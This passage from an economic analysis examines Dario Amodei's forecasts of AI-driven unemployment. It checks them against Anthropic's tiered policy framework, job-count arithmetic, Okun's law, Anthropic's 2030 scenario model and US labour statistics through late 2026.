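Amodei accepts that paying employers to keep staff they do not need is inefficient, but he expects the productivity gains from AI to cover the cost. That is plausible if AI brings the growth he predicts, but the policies would be much harder to afford if AI displaces many people and growth stays ordinary.

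### Anthropic's plans for 5%, 10% and higher unemployment

Along with the essay, Anthropic (2026) released an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States. It ties policies to the unemployment rate in three tiers.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline economy | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for retaining staff, training grants |
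| 2. Recession-level disruption | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people without benefits |
| 3. Transformative disruption | "Exceeding historical peaks" | Income support lasting years, with new taxes and a universal basic income as options to study |

The document does not give the 25% figure that some press reports mention. That figure may come from reading "historical peaks" as the annual rate for 1933, which was 24.9%. Amodei's range of 10–20% would then lie entirely below the third tier. If the peak is instead the highest monthly rate since 1948, the third tier starts just above 14.8% and includes about half of his range. The 10% he mentioned at Davos matches the second tier exactly.

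Despite this match, the 10% is part of a scenario, not a forecast. Anthropic gives the tiers no dates or probabilities, and writes that it cannot forecast AI's capabilities with confidence even a few years ahead. It based its recommendations on AI that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within about a year.

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar and the government measures it regularly. But the rate can fall while the job market weakens. Anthropic partly allows for this in the framework by asking governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation as well.

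The monthly payments in the second tier would also go to people entering the labour market who have searched for some time without finding a job. This fills a gap in Amodei's January proposals, which offered little to graduates who couldn't find a first job. But the payments would not start until national unemployment reached about 10%. Junior office jobs could shrink a great deal before then, since most workers are neither new graduates nor in offices.

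Anthropic says that American research on wage insurance is encouraging, but that studies from Canada and Germany are less so. It also acknowledges that the investment accounts would do little for people displaced soon, because savings need years to grow. For the third tier, the company says it is not ready to recommend specific policies. Its list of possible taxes includes one on AI use, measured in tokens, which resembles the tax Amodei had suggested to Axios a year earlier.

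In the framework, Anthropic also promises that if disruption reaches the second tier, it will support regulations and incentives for companies that "manage the pace of displacement" as AI spreads. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others.

### November and December 2026: old quotations and a new remark

In September 2026 Amodei began to argue that the AI industry should slow down, at first for safety reasons. He wrote that an extra year or two to improve alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk that "something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

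Jobs became part of the argument in December. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei posted on X on Sunday 6 December that the American industry should not pause AI development unless China did too. He put the chances of China joining a pause at "very low", "but we should try". This report, originally from Reuters, does not mention employment, but two shorter ones do. In 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, Amodei says that AI deployment may need to slow because of the risks to employment. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), those risks "may constrain" the speed of deployment in the United States.

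"May need to slow" sounds like advice, whereas "may constrain" could be a prediction that voters or regulators will be an obstacle. Neither report quotes Amodei on jobs, so it is unclear which he meant. Both versions concern deployment, the use of AI by companies and the public, and a slower rollout could protect jobs even if laboratories kept building better models.

He may have meant that the government should slow deployment once job losses become severe, which would repeat the June framework. If he meant that it should happen soon, he was going well beyond the framework, which reserves such rules for unemployment of about 10%; the rate in November was 4%. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists controls on chip exports among the measures for slowing AI worldwide. Those controls would slow the development of AI abroad but do little to protect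 the job of an American paralegal.

Other articles from these weeks mostly repeat older statements. The table gives the probable origin of each statement and also includes two earlier examples from the summer.

| Article | What it repeats | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| IT之家, 11 June 2026 | Half of junior white-collar jobs; 10–20% unemployment | Axios, 28 May 2025 |
| Lichtenberg, 24 July 2026 | AI replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts | *60 Minutes*, 16 November 2025 |
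| Thakker, 23 November 2026 | Video games for people whom AI leaves jobless | Amodei's years at OpenAI |
| Puri, 25 November 2026 | Entry-level white-collar jobs at risk within five years | Axios, 28 May 2025; *60 Minutes*, 16 November 2025 |

*Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) is the most likely to mislead, because anyone who counts five years from the article will put the deadline in November 2031, a year and a half after the original one. *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses* (Thakker, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal profile's report that Amodei once suggested immersive games as something for jobless people to do. If the report is right, he was thinking about unemployment from AI before Anthropic existed, which is slight evidence against the charge that he invented the worry to sell Claude.

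### Why did the emphasis change?

In his July article, Lichtenberg describes Amodei as moderating his position in May and escalating again in June. New evidence seems unlikely to explain the softer tone in May. Amodei cited economists' arguments rather than data when he spoke beside Dimon, and evidence that had reassured him in May should still have reassured him in June. Some reassuring evidence was available in May. Unemployment had barely moved in the year since the Axios interview, and Amodei may have known some of the results that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published in July. McCrory's analysis drew on 18 months of internal research and found no material effect of AI on unemployment.

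Amodei himself cited evidence for the call to slow down. In September, he said the speed of progress was a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). That evidence concerns what AI can do and gives little indication of how many people employers will dismiss.

Business Insider, as relayed by IT之家, gave another explanation, that AI executives including Amodei and Altman were talking less about unemployment and more about shared benefits because their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The timing fits Amodei's remarks in May, and investors might well prefer a company that expects less public anger. It does not fit his warning of lasting job losses in June or his call for a slowdown in September, both of which came before the sale. In the June essay, he also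 rejected "completely" the idea that AI needs better marketing. It is unclear which tone would help a share sale more, because investors may see a product that replaces employees as very valuable.

Lichtenberg also suggests political pressure. In May, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and faced difficult questions about regulation, so talk of a "bloodbath" may have become politically risky. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Amodei. His June essay was hardly an attempt to placate Washington, since he called for a government power to block dangerous models and a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He also wrote that a public backlash had made policymakers "unusually open" to acting early, so politics may even have encouraged him to present them with a warning and a list of proposals.

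The simplest explanation may be that he was addressing different audiences. At the May briefing he sat beside the head of a bank and spoke about what companies could do with their existing staff. The June essay was for policymakers, who have to plan for the possibility that companies choose layoffs. He included the other side of the argument both times, with a caveat about speed in May and a hope for "new economic opportunities" in June. Davos doesn't fit this explanation well, because he had warned an audience full of executives there about 10% unemployment without softening it much.

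## How many lost jobs it takes to reach 10% or 20% unemployment

Neither Amodei nor Axios published a calculation connecting the two halves of the May 2025 forecast, the lost entry-level jobs and the unemployment of 10–20%. The one below is original, though economists have made similar ones. It estimates what would happen to the unemployment rate if these job losses were the only change:

new rate = old rate + (employment × share of jobs that are entry-level white-collar × fraction eliminated × fraction of those people still looking for work) ÷ labour force

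The old unemployment rate, employment and the labour force come from official statistics, and the fraction eliminated, one half, comes from the forecast. The result depends mostly on the other two quantities, which are uncertain.

In round numbers, the United States has a labour force of 170 million and an unemployment rate of 4.2%, so about 7.1 million people are unemployed and 162.9 million have jobs. A rate of 10% would mean 17 million unemployed, or 9.9 million more than now. A rate of 20% would mean 34 million, or 26.9 million more. Suppose that half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear and that everyone who loses one keeps looking for work but finds none. For unemployment to reach 10%, there would have to be 19.7 million such jobs to begin with, about 12% of all employment. For it to reach 20%, there would have to be 53.7 million, about 33%.

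The choice of month hardly matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives exact figures for October 2026 of 170.7 million people in the labour force and a 4.1% unemployment rate. With those figures, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by 10.0 million to reach 10% unemployment and by 27.1 million to reach 20%.

### How many of these jobs exist

On the day the Axios article appeared, Sloan (2025), in *What do people do all day?*, complained that it didn't include the number of entry-level white-collar jobs. He started his own guess from the roughly 40 million Americans in "professional and related occupations". If a tenth of them hold entry-level jobs, eliminating half of those jobs would put two million people out of work and raise unemployment by only 1.2 points, to 5.4%. A tenth is probably too low, and his starting figure excludes managers,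 accountants and clerks.

ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, putting entry-level white-collar jobs at "less than 15 percent" of the labour force. It calculates that losing half of them over five years would mean losing about 2.6 million jobs a year. ITIF does not explain where the 15% comes from, but it has no reason to exaggerate, since it is arguing that the danger is small. At the 15% upper limit, there would be 25.5 million of these jobs. If half of them disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would reach 11.7%.

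The Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks down broad groups of occupations by age, which allows a rough check. Age is a poor substitute for seniority, but the Bureau's tables do not cover experience. The obvious groups to count are managers, professionals and office support staff. These groups include many people who don't work in offices, notably teachers and nurses, whom one can remove using the Bureau's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. After removing them, the 2025 figures for office support staff and the 2024 figures for managers and professionals add up to about 4.8 million workers under 25 and 19.9 million under 35.

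An age limit of 25 is too low because it would exclude every first-year associate at a law firm; the 2024 table has no lawyers under 25. But many 33-year-olds have a decade of experience and manage staff, so a limit of 35 is too high. If half of the workers aged 25 to 34 are under 30, the total under 30 is about 12.4 million, or 8% of employment. This is probably the best single estimate.

Industry figures give another estimate of the number of entry-level white-collar jobs. The finance, information, and professional and business services sectors had 34 million jobs in June 2026, about 22% of the total, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). The data company Coresignal found that entry-level roles made up 30.6% of American job advertisements. Applying that share to the 34 million gives 10.4 million jobs. This may be too high, because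 firms have to refill junior posts more often and so advertise them more, but it also leaves out office staff in hospitals, factories and government.

| Estimate | Jobs | Share of employment | Unemployment if half go and nobody finds other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan's guess | 4.0 million | 2% | 5.4% |
| Office and professional workers under 25 | 4.8 million | 3% | 5.6% |
| Three white-collar sectors, with Coresignal's share | 10.4 million | 6% | 7.3% |
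| Office and professional workers under 30 | 12.4 million | 8% | 7.8% |
| Office and professional workers under 35 | 19.9 million | 12% | 10.1% |
| ITIF's upper limit | 25.5 million | 16% | 11.7% |
| Under 35, with teachers, health professionals and sales staff | 32.0 million | 20% | 13.6% |

A defensible range for entry-level white-collar jobs is 3% to 12% of employment, and ITIF's limit is not absurd. None of the estimates comes near the 33% needed for 20% unemployment. Managers, professionals and office support staff of all ages hold about 54% of American jobs, and a JPMorgan economist quoted by Fortune (2025) puts white-collar knowledge workers at nearly 45%. For entry-level jobs to reach 33% of employment, between three fifths and three quarters of all white-collar jobs would have to be entry-level.

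The professions usually mentioned in this debate are also small. In 2024, 2.2 million people under 35 worked as software developers, lawyers, paralegals, accountants, financial analysts or management consultants. If half of them lost their jobs, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.7 percentage points. Most other junior white-collar workers have jobs like customer service, payroll or managing a shop's accounts, so the forecast depends on AI replacing them too.

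### People who find other work

All of these rates assume that nobody who loses a job finds another, which has never been true. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) gives the latest results of the survey of displaced workers that ITIF cites. Nearly two-thirds were working again, and 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force, which leaves a little under a fifth still looking for work. If the same share of workers were still looking after the job losses Amodei forecasts, employers would have to eliminate about 55 million jobs, a third of all employment, to bring unemployment to 10%.

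Entry-level workers may do better than the people in that survey. Fortune (2026) reports that a Goldman Sachs study of 40 years of data found that younger workers who lost jobs to technology adjusted more easily, by changing occupation and learning new skills. But a fifth is too optimistic for losses on the scale Amodei describes. The survey took place when unemployment was low, and millions of people losing similar jobs at once would compete for the same vacancies. A displaced analyst who takes a café job doesn't reduce total unemployment if the café would otherwise have hired another unemployed applicant. And if AI is improving at most kinds of office work at once, as Amodei argues, there will be fewer vacancies that suit her.

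Goldman Sachs economists expect AI to displace 6–7% of jobs, or about 10 to 11 million, and to raise unemployment by about 0.6 points at the peak, or 1 million people, according to Fortune (2026). At the peak, then, unemployment rises by about one person for every ten displaced over the whole period. The main reason is that Goldman Sachs assumes companies will take about ten years to adopt AI, so most of the people displaced in the early years find work before the later ones lose their jobs. In a Goldman Sachs podcast, the economist Joseph Briggs raised the share displaced to 9% of workers, or 15 million people, and still expected unemployment to rise by less than one point in any year.

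Briggs adds that the effects would be much larger if the losses came early. This matters for Amodei's forecast, whose time horizon runs from one year to five. Take ITIF's upper limit, under which about 13 million jobs disappear, and suppose that everyone who loses one needs six months to find another:

- **Over five years**, 2.6 million people lose their jobs each year. About 1.3 million of them are looking for work at any time, and the unemployment rate is 5.0%.
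- **Over one year**, all 13 million lose their jobs within twelve months. By the end, 6.5 million are looking for work, and the rate is 8.0%.

The same number of lost jobs therefore raises unemployment by either 0.8 or 3.8 percentage points. For unemployment to reach 10% in the slower version, people would have to look for work for nearly four years on average. In October 2026 the average unemployed person had been looking for 27 weeks.

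A low national unemployment rate can hide a great deal of harm to one group. American manufacturing had 3 million fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000, a fall of 18%, yet unemployment in 2006 averaged only 4.6%, as Axios points out. Many of the workers had retired early or taken jobs at lower pay. Halving the 12.4 million jobs held by people under 30 would remove twice as many jobs in less time, so unemployment could rise more than it did then.

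### People who leave, and people whom nobody hires

The unemployment rate also misses people who stop looking for work. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected from economists in March 2026 of how far AI might reduce labour force participation. If 10 million people lost their jobs and all kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.2% to 10.1%. If they all stopped looking, it would rise only to 4.5%. Departures can hide much smaller changes too. The labour force shrank by 1 million in the year to November 2026, according to Rainey, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI.

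Employers can also halve the number of junior jobs without dismissing anybody. Suppose a bank's analysts stay for three years before they are promoted or leave. If the bank recruits half as many each year, it will have half as many analysts after three years. In the formula, each post that the bank no longer fills counts as a lost job, just like a layoff, but new graduates go without work instead of existing staff.

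Graduates alone could raise the national unemployment rate to 10% only if a very large number of them were out of work. In October 2026, 3.1 million of the 7.1 million unemployed were entering or re-entering the labour force, including teenagers looking for a first job and parents returning to work. Even this broader group would have to more than quadruple to bring the rate to 10% without a rise in other unemployment.

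### Lost spending

The adjustments so far have all reduced the effect on unemployment, but lost spending could increase it. People without a salary eat out less and put off buying a car, so restaurants and car dealers need fewer staff. Halving the office jobs held by people under 30 would remove 6.2 million jobs. If everyone who lost those jobs stayed unemployed, unemployment would reach 10% if six jobs elsewhere were lost for every ten office jobs. It would reach 20% if 33 jobs elsewhere were lost for every ten.

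ITIF argues that spending works in the opposite direction. Graduates who can't find work will still spend savings, government benefits or their parents' money, and the companies they buy from will need staff. If a company's customers increase from 1 million to 1.1 million, it needs roughly 10% more workers, and it may have to hire and train those graduates. This explains why spending would not collapse, but not why it would grow. Parents who pay an unemployed daughter's rent have less to spend on themselves, and she would spend more if she had a salary.

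ITIF's better argument, from Atkinson, is that whoever receives the saved salaries will spend them. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the displaced workers did, or spend it later. That could easily happen for a year or two, especially if the gains go to people who are already rich. A recession with other causes would make the fall in spending worse, and Axios warns that the decline in white-collar work could then turn into a "bloodbath".

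### What it would take to reach each figure

Amodei's lower figure of 10% is arithmetically possible, but only if several uncertain quantities all turn out high. Unemployment reaches 10% if entry-level white-collar jobs make up 12% of employment and nobody who loses one finds other work or gives up looking. If the share is a more realistic 8%, and half of the people who lose these jobs are still looking for work, unemployment reaches 6.0%. That would be a serious deterioration, with 3.1 million more people unemployed, but less than a third of the increase needed to reach 10%. To make up the difference, employers would have to eliminate more than two other jobs for each entry-level one.

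Losing entry-level jobs alone would not raise unemployment to 20%, the top of the range. Even if AI eliminated all 12.4 million jobs held by people under 30, rather than half, and none of those workers found other work, unemployment would be 11.5%. Reaching 20% would require experienced staff to lose their jobs as well, or a deep recession. The misquotation in which half of *all* white-collar jobs disappear would fit 20% much better, because it implies the loss of about 44 million jobs, and unemployment of about 30% if nobody found other work. The 20% figure is consistent with the Axios sentence, which doesn't limit the unemployment to junior jobs. But it is a separate and much bolder forecast, and Amodei would need to explain which other jobs disappear.

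The 10% unemployment that Amodei mentioned at Davos is easier to defend, because he did not tie it to junior jobs. In January 2026, 7.4 million people were unemployed, and reaching 10% would take another 9.8 million. If nobody who lost a job found other work, about one white-collar job in nine, at any level of seniority, would have to disappear. If half of them did, it would be two in nine, which would still be an extraordinary loss.

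## Whether rapid growth and 10% unemployment can coexist

At Davos, Amodei described job losses alongside an economy growing by 5% or 10% a year. Most economists would expect growth that fast to reduce unemployment, because companies that sell more usually need more staff.

### Okun's law

This pattern is called Okun's law, after the American economist Arthur Okun. A simple version is:

change in the unemployment rate = −0.5 × (GDP growth − normal growth)

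Normal growth, the rate at which unemployment stays the same, is roughly 2% a year in the United States. Each extra point of growth above that rate over a year lowers unemployment by about half a point. The AI boom has probably followed this pattern so far. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that data-centre construction and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and left out any effect of people using AI at work.

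Unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026. The formula predicts that a year of 5% growth would bring it down to 2.8%, and a year of 10% growth to 0.3%. The second result is impossible in practice, since some people are always between jobs, but the formula clearly links faster growth to lower unemployment. By the same formula, GDP would have to shrink by about 9% for unemployment to rise to 10% within a year.

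Ball, Leigh and Loungani tested the law in *Okun's Law* (2013), using American data since 1948 and data from twenty advanced economies since 1980. They found it strong and stable in most countries, and rejected the popular idea that recent recoveries had been "jobless", with employment lagging unusually far behind output. In their 2016 revision they were slightly more cautious, calling the relationship "fairly stable" and accounts of jobless recoveries "flawed or exaggerated".

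Okun's law relates growth to changes in unemployment, so it allows fast growth while unemployment is high. The American economy grew by more than 8% a year between 1933 and 1937, while unemployment fell from 24.9% to 14.3%. Amodei was therefore wrong if he meant that high growth and high unemployment had never occurred together, though unemployment *rising* to 10% during a boom would be new.

The law assumes that extra output takes extra workers. Growth in GDP is roughly the sum of two things:

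GDP growth ≈ growth in the number of people working + growth in output per worker

When GDP suddenly grows by 5%, employment usually rises too, because output per worker grows too slowly to account for the increase. If machines supply the extra output, output per worker rises instead, and the economy's normal growth rate is higher than 2%. If unemployment climbs from 4% to 10% over four years, the number of people working falls by a little over 1% a year, even with a slowly growing labour force. Output per worker would then have to rise by about 6.4% a year for GDP to grow by 5%, and by about 11.4% for GDP to grow by 10%. The combination Amodei described at Davos is therefore arithmetically possible, but output per worker, which usually grows by less than 2% a year, would have to grow about four to seven times as fast as usual.

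### A model built from tasks

In September 2026, economists at Anthropic published a model in which rapid growth and high unemployment can occur together. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's web page *What will our economic future look like?*, where readers can try their own assumptions in the model, uses a nurse as an example. AI does not affect some of her tasks, such as bathing a patient. It speeds up others, such as drafting discharge instructions, and takes over others, such as ordering supplies. It also adds tasks, such as reviewing a care plan proposed by an AI.

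Five quantities describe what AI does to work in the model:

- *m*, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects
- *d*, how much of that work people actually use AI for
- *a*, the productivity gain where they use it, as a natural logarithm (0.45 means 57% more output for the same cost)
- *ψ*, the share of AI's work that it does outright, without a worker
- *ρ*, the number of new human tasks for each task that AI takes over

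Multiplying *m* by *d* gives the share of all work done with AI. The economists put this at 1.4% in mid-2026, because AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work. The gain in productivity across the economy is then approximately:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is workers' share of national income. In the middle scenario for 2030, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because companies also install more machines and computers to do the automated work.

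A second equation gives the number of people who have to move. The model has two groups of workers. "Cognitive" occupations cover managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff, about 62% of employment, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, is in the other group. (The division is crude. Anthropic's page suggests nursing as a job for displaced programmers, but registered nurses are in the cognitive group.) As AI spreads, employment in the other group has to grow by approximately:

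(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + 0.5 × (1 − ψ) × m × d × a

The part before the plus sign is the work AI takes over, minus the new work it creates for people. The part after it comes from workers AI merely makes faster. Cheaper work attracts more customers, but in this model the extra demand uses up only half of the labour saved, so the other half has to go elsewhere.

That 0.5 matters for the argument Amodei made beside Jamie Dimon in May 2026, that people could stay busy with the remaining 10% of their jobs. His argument requires demand to grow as fast as productivity, but Korinek and his co-authors assume it grows more slowly. They acknowledge that published estimates of this value range from below one to above one. If it is above one, demand for workers whom AI makes faster would rise, and only full automation would displace workers. Some economists who commented on a draft questioned whether the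 affected occupations would shrink at all.

### Why displaced workers become unemployed

Moving millions of people into other occupations would not raise unemployment if they all moved at once. Each month, the model updates the number of unemployed people like this:

unemployed next month = unemployed now + people who quit + people laid off − people who find jobs

Two frictions keep the total high. One is the difficulty of changing occupation. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job move between the two groups. From this, the economists calculate that searching in the other group is 17% as effective as searching in one's own. They lower this to 8% in the middle scenario and 4% in the most extreme one, because managers and professionals already switch groups less often than sales and office staff, and because switching gets harder when many people attempt it at once.

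The other friction is pay. If the salaries of cognitive workers fell immediately to whatever level employers would accept, companies would keep nearly all of them. Salaries fall slowly, however, so companies lay people off. The economists assume that half of the gap between actual pay and this lower level remains after a year. They also reran the most extreme scenario with other values:

| Pay gap left after a year | Cognitive workers' pay in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
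|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| 50% (standard assumption) | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 13.9% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 15.2% |

The same AI, spreading at the same speed, can leave unemployment at 3% or at 15%. Even the 3% outcome is bad for cognitive workers, who would keep their jobs at little more than half the pay. Korinek and colleagues say that there is no agreed value for this quantity. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which makes the lower rows more plausible, but people who change jobs often accept less. A forecast of 10% unemployment therefore depends partly on what happens to pay, which Amodei has said little about.

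### The three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The table gives their main assumptions and their results for January 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
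| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among people from cognitive occupations | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

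Without AI, growth in the model is 2% and unemployment is 3.8%. In the modest scenario, AI's effect on either number is hard to detect. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than in any year of the 1990s boom, yet unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. About 2.5% of all workers lose jobs in cognitive work, and by 2030 most of them have found jobs outside it.

In the extreme scenario, too many people have to change occupation at once. The results imply that cognitive jobs equal to about 13% of the labour force disappear in three and a half years. Jobs in other occupations grow by only about 5% of the labour force, so unemployment rises by the remaining 8 percentage points. These proportions are close to those in the simple job count, where losing two in nine white-collar jobs produced 10% unemployment if half of the people who lost them found other work.

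The economists write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them", and that none of the three can yet be ruled out. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize".

### Where Amodei's figures fall

At Davos, Amodei paired 10% unemployment with growth of "five or 10%". Pairing it with 5% growth fits the model badly, because growth of 5.4% in the model comes with unemployment of only 4.6%. Even if pay hardly adjusts, unemployment in the substantial scenario reaches 5.2%.

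The higher growth figure fits better. On a straight line between the substantial and extreme scenarios, 10% growth would go with unemployment of about 8%, and 10% unemployment with growth of about 13%. This is a crude estimate, and runs of the model based on a survey point to less unemployment. The economists asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and worked out the economy that each person's answers implied. The top quarter of results for growth began at 10% a year, but the top quarter for unemployment began at only about 6%. (These need not be the same people, and the runs kept some of the milder assumptions of the substantial scenario.)

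In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, GDP in January 2030 is 40% higher than in mid-2026, an average of about 10% growth a year, and unemployment ends the period at 11.9%. This closely resembles Amodei's example if he had several years of growth in mind rather than a single year. He presented that combination at Davos as the "signature" of AI, but some of the economists who read the draft thought the scenario was "better read as a thought experiment".

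The model reaches 10% unemployment only if most of its inputs are set close to their extreme values. The share of work done with AI must rise roughly twentyfold from its mid-2026 level by 2030. AI must do nearly all of that work without a person and create hardly any new tasks for people. Displaced workers must find it much harder than usual to change occupation, and pay must fall slowly. Anthropic says such a scenario would probably require AI that improves itself and rapid adoption. About 10% of the people surveyed held views in line with this scenario. Amodei's expectations are close to most of these assumptions, except for rapid adoption, since he told Bloomberg that large companies could take years to learn to use AI.

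The extreme scenario can reach the bottom of the May 2025 range of 10–20%, but none of the published runs comes near the top. The highest unemployment rate among them is 15.2%, in a run where pay adjusts very slowly. The scenarios stop four months before the forecast period ends in May 2030, and unemployment in the extreme one would probably still be rising.

The model cannot test the forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear. It doesn't distinguish junior from senior workers, and it assumes that people entering the labour force are spread across jobs and unemployment in the same proportions as everyone else. If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer graduates, graduates would make up a far larger share of the unemployed than the model assumes.

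### Who would buy the extra output?

The economists leave out recessions, financial crises, government policy, political opposition to AI, catastrophic risks and rapid advances in robotics. The omission that matters most to whether growth and unemployment can coexist is spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge that job losses in their model cannot cause further job losses by reducing demand.

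This matters most in the extreme scenario, where GDP is a third larger but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The additional income goes to the owners of capital, so they would have to buy or invest in nearly all the extra output. If they spent and invested less than that, unemployment would be higher than 11.9% and growth lower than 15.4%. That would make 10% unemployment more likely and rapid growth less likely, and the result would look more like an ordinary recession than the boom Amodei described.

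The growth figure also depends on heavy investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Capital in the model is worth about three and a half years of output, so the extra capital equals nearly two years of output, and it has to be built in three and a half years on top of normal investment. The economists say they chose a high value for how readily capital expands because computing equipment is quick to build and investors around the world can pay for it. With a much lower value, GDP rises by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage falls 9% below its level without AI. A further reason for caution is Furman's estimate that the data-centre boom has so far added only about 0.3% to GDP on its own, largely because most of the equipment is imported.

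The model's other omissions mainly affect its unemployment figure. It leaves out robots, which could raise unemployment by taking over physical jobs, where pay rises by a third and employers would therefore gain the most from automation. But its labour force does not shrink when displaced workers retire or stop looking for work, so its unemployment rate may be too high.

### Doubts about growth

Outside economists have disputed the growth more than the unemployment. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation, though they describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI". They report that Amodei has spoken of 10–15% annual growth, more than he suggested at Davos. Alex Imas was also among the economists Amodei cited in May.

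According to Nolan, Ben Moll thinks explosive growth would require five things: automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, demand would have to keep up with all the new output, the world would have to avoid a major cyber incident that destroys trust and investment, and AI would have to start improving itself. He suspects that people in the AI industry expect such growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy. This fits Amodei's Davos interview, where his main example was programming at Anthropic.

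History supports the sceptics. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that the great inventions of the past 150 years apparently never changed America's long-run growth rate of about 2%, though they may have been needed to sustain it. Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic model, explains why in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), an article translated by the Chinese site Huxiu. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Even if AI drafts a building's plans in a minute, construction still takes as long as the bricklayers need. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, but that this would take decades.

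Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 2026, on leave from Stanford University, but his caution about growth predates the job, as he had finished the article before Anthropic approached him. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that another model, which Jones built with Christopher Tonetti, has output only 4% higher by 2040. The substantial scenario has twice that gain by 2030. The two results are compatible because the Anthropic scenarios only work out what follows from given assumptions, but the gap shows how much the results depend on the assumptions chosen.

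If Moll and Imas are right that growth will be 4–5%, the Anthropic model implies unemployment below 5%. Unemployment of 10% would then require a cause that the model leaves out, such as a financial crisis or a collapse in spending, which would also lower growth.

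## US employment and AI capability since May 2025

US unemployment was slightly lower eighteen months after Amodei's Axios interview than at the time of the interview. The table shows the rates the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published for selected months.

| | May 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2026 | June 2026 | Oct 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% |

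About 6.9 million people were unemployed in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

The unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat healthier than it was. The share of people aged 16 and over with a job fell from 59.7% in May 2025 to 59.3% in November 2026. Unemployment fell anyway, because a smaller share of people were working or looking for work. But counting everyone behind that drop in participation as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 5%.

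Hiring was slow too. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026 and 47,000 a month from September to November. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with net immigration close to zero, 47,000 a month is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. The November losses were mostly outside offices. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, according to Rainey, and the financial sector lost 5,000.

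The unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The national rate rose about half as much over the same period, so a general slowdown probably explains part of the increase. SIEPR's researchers think AI may explain another part, because junior jobs often involve routine research, analysis and writing. But most of those three years came before the Axios interview, so a large part of the rise cannot count as Amodei's forecast coming true.

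### Anthropic's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers

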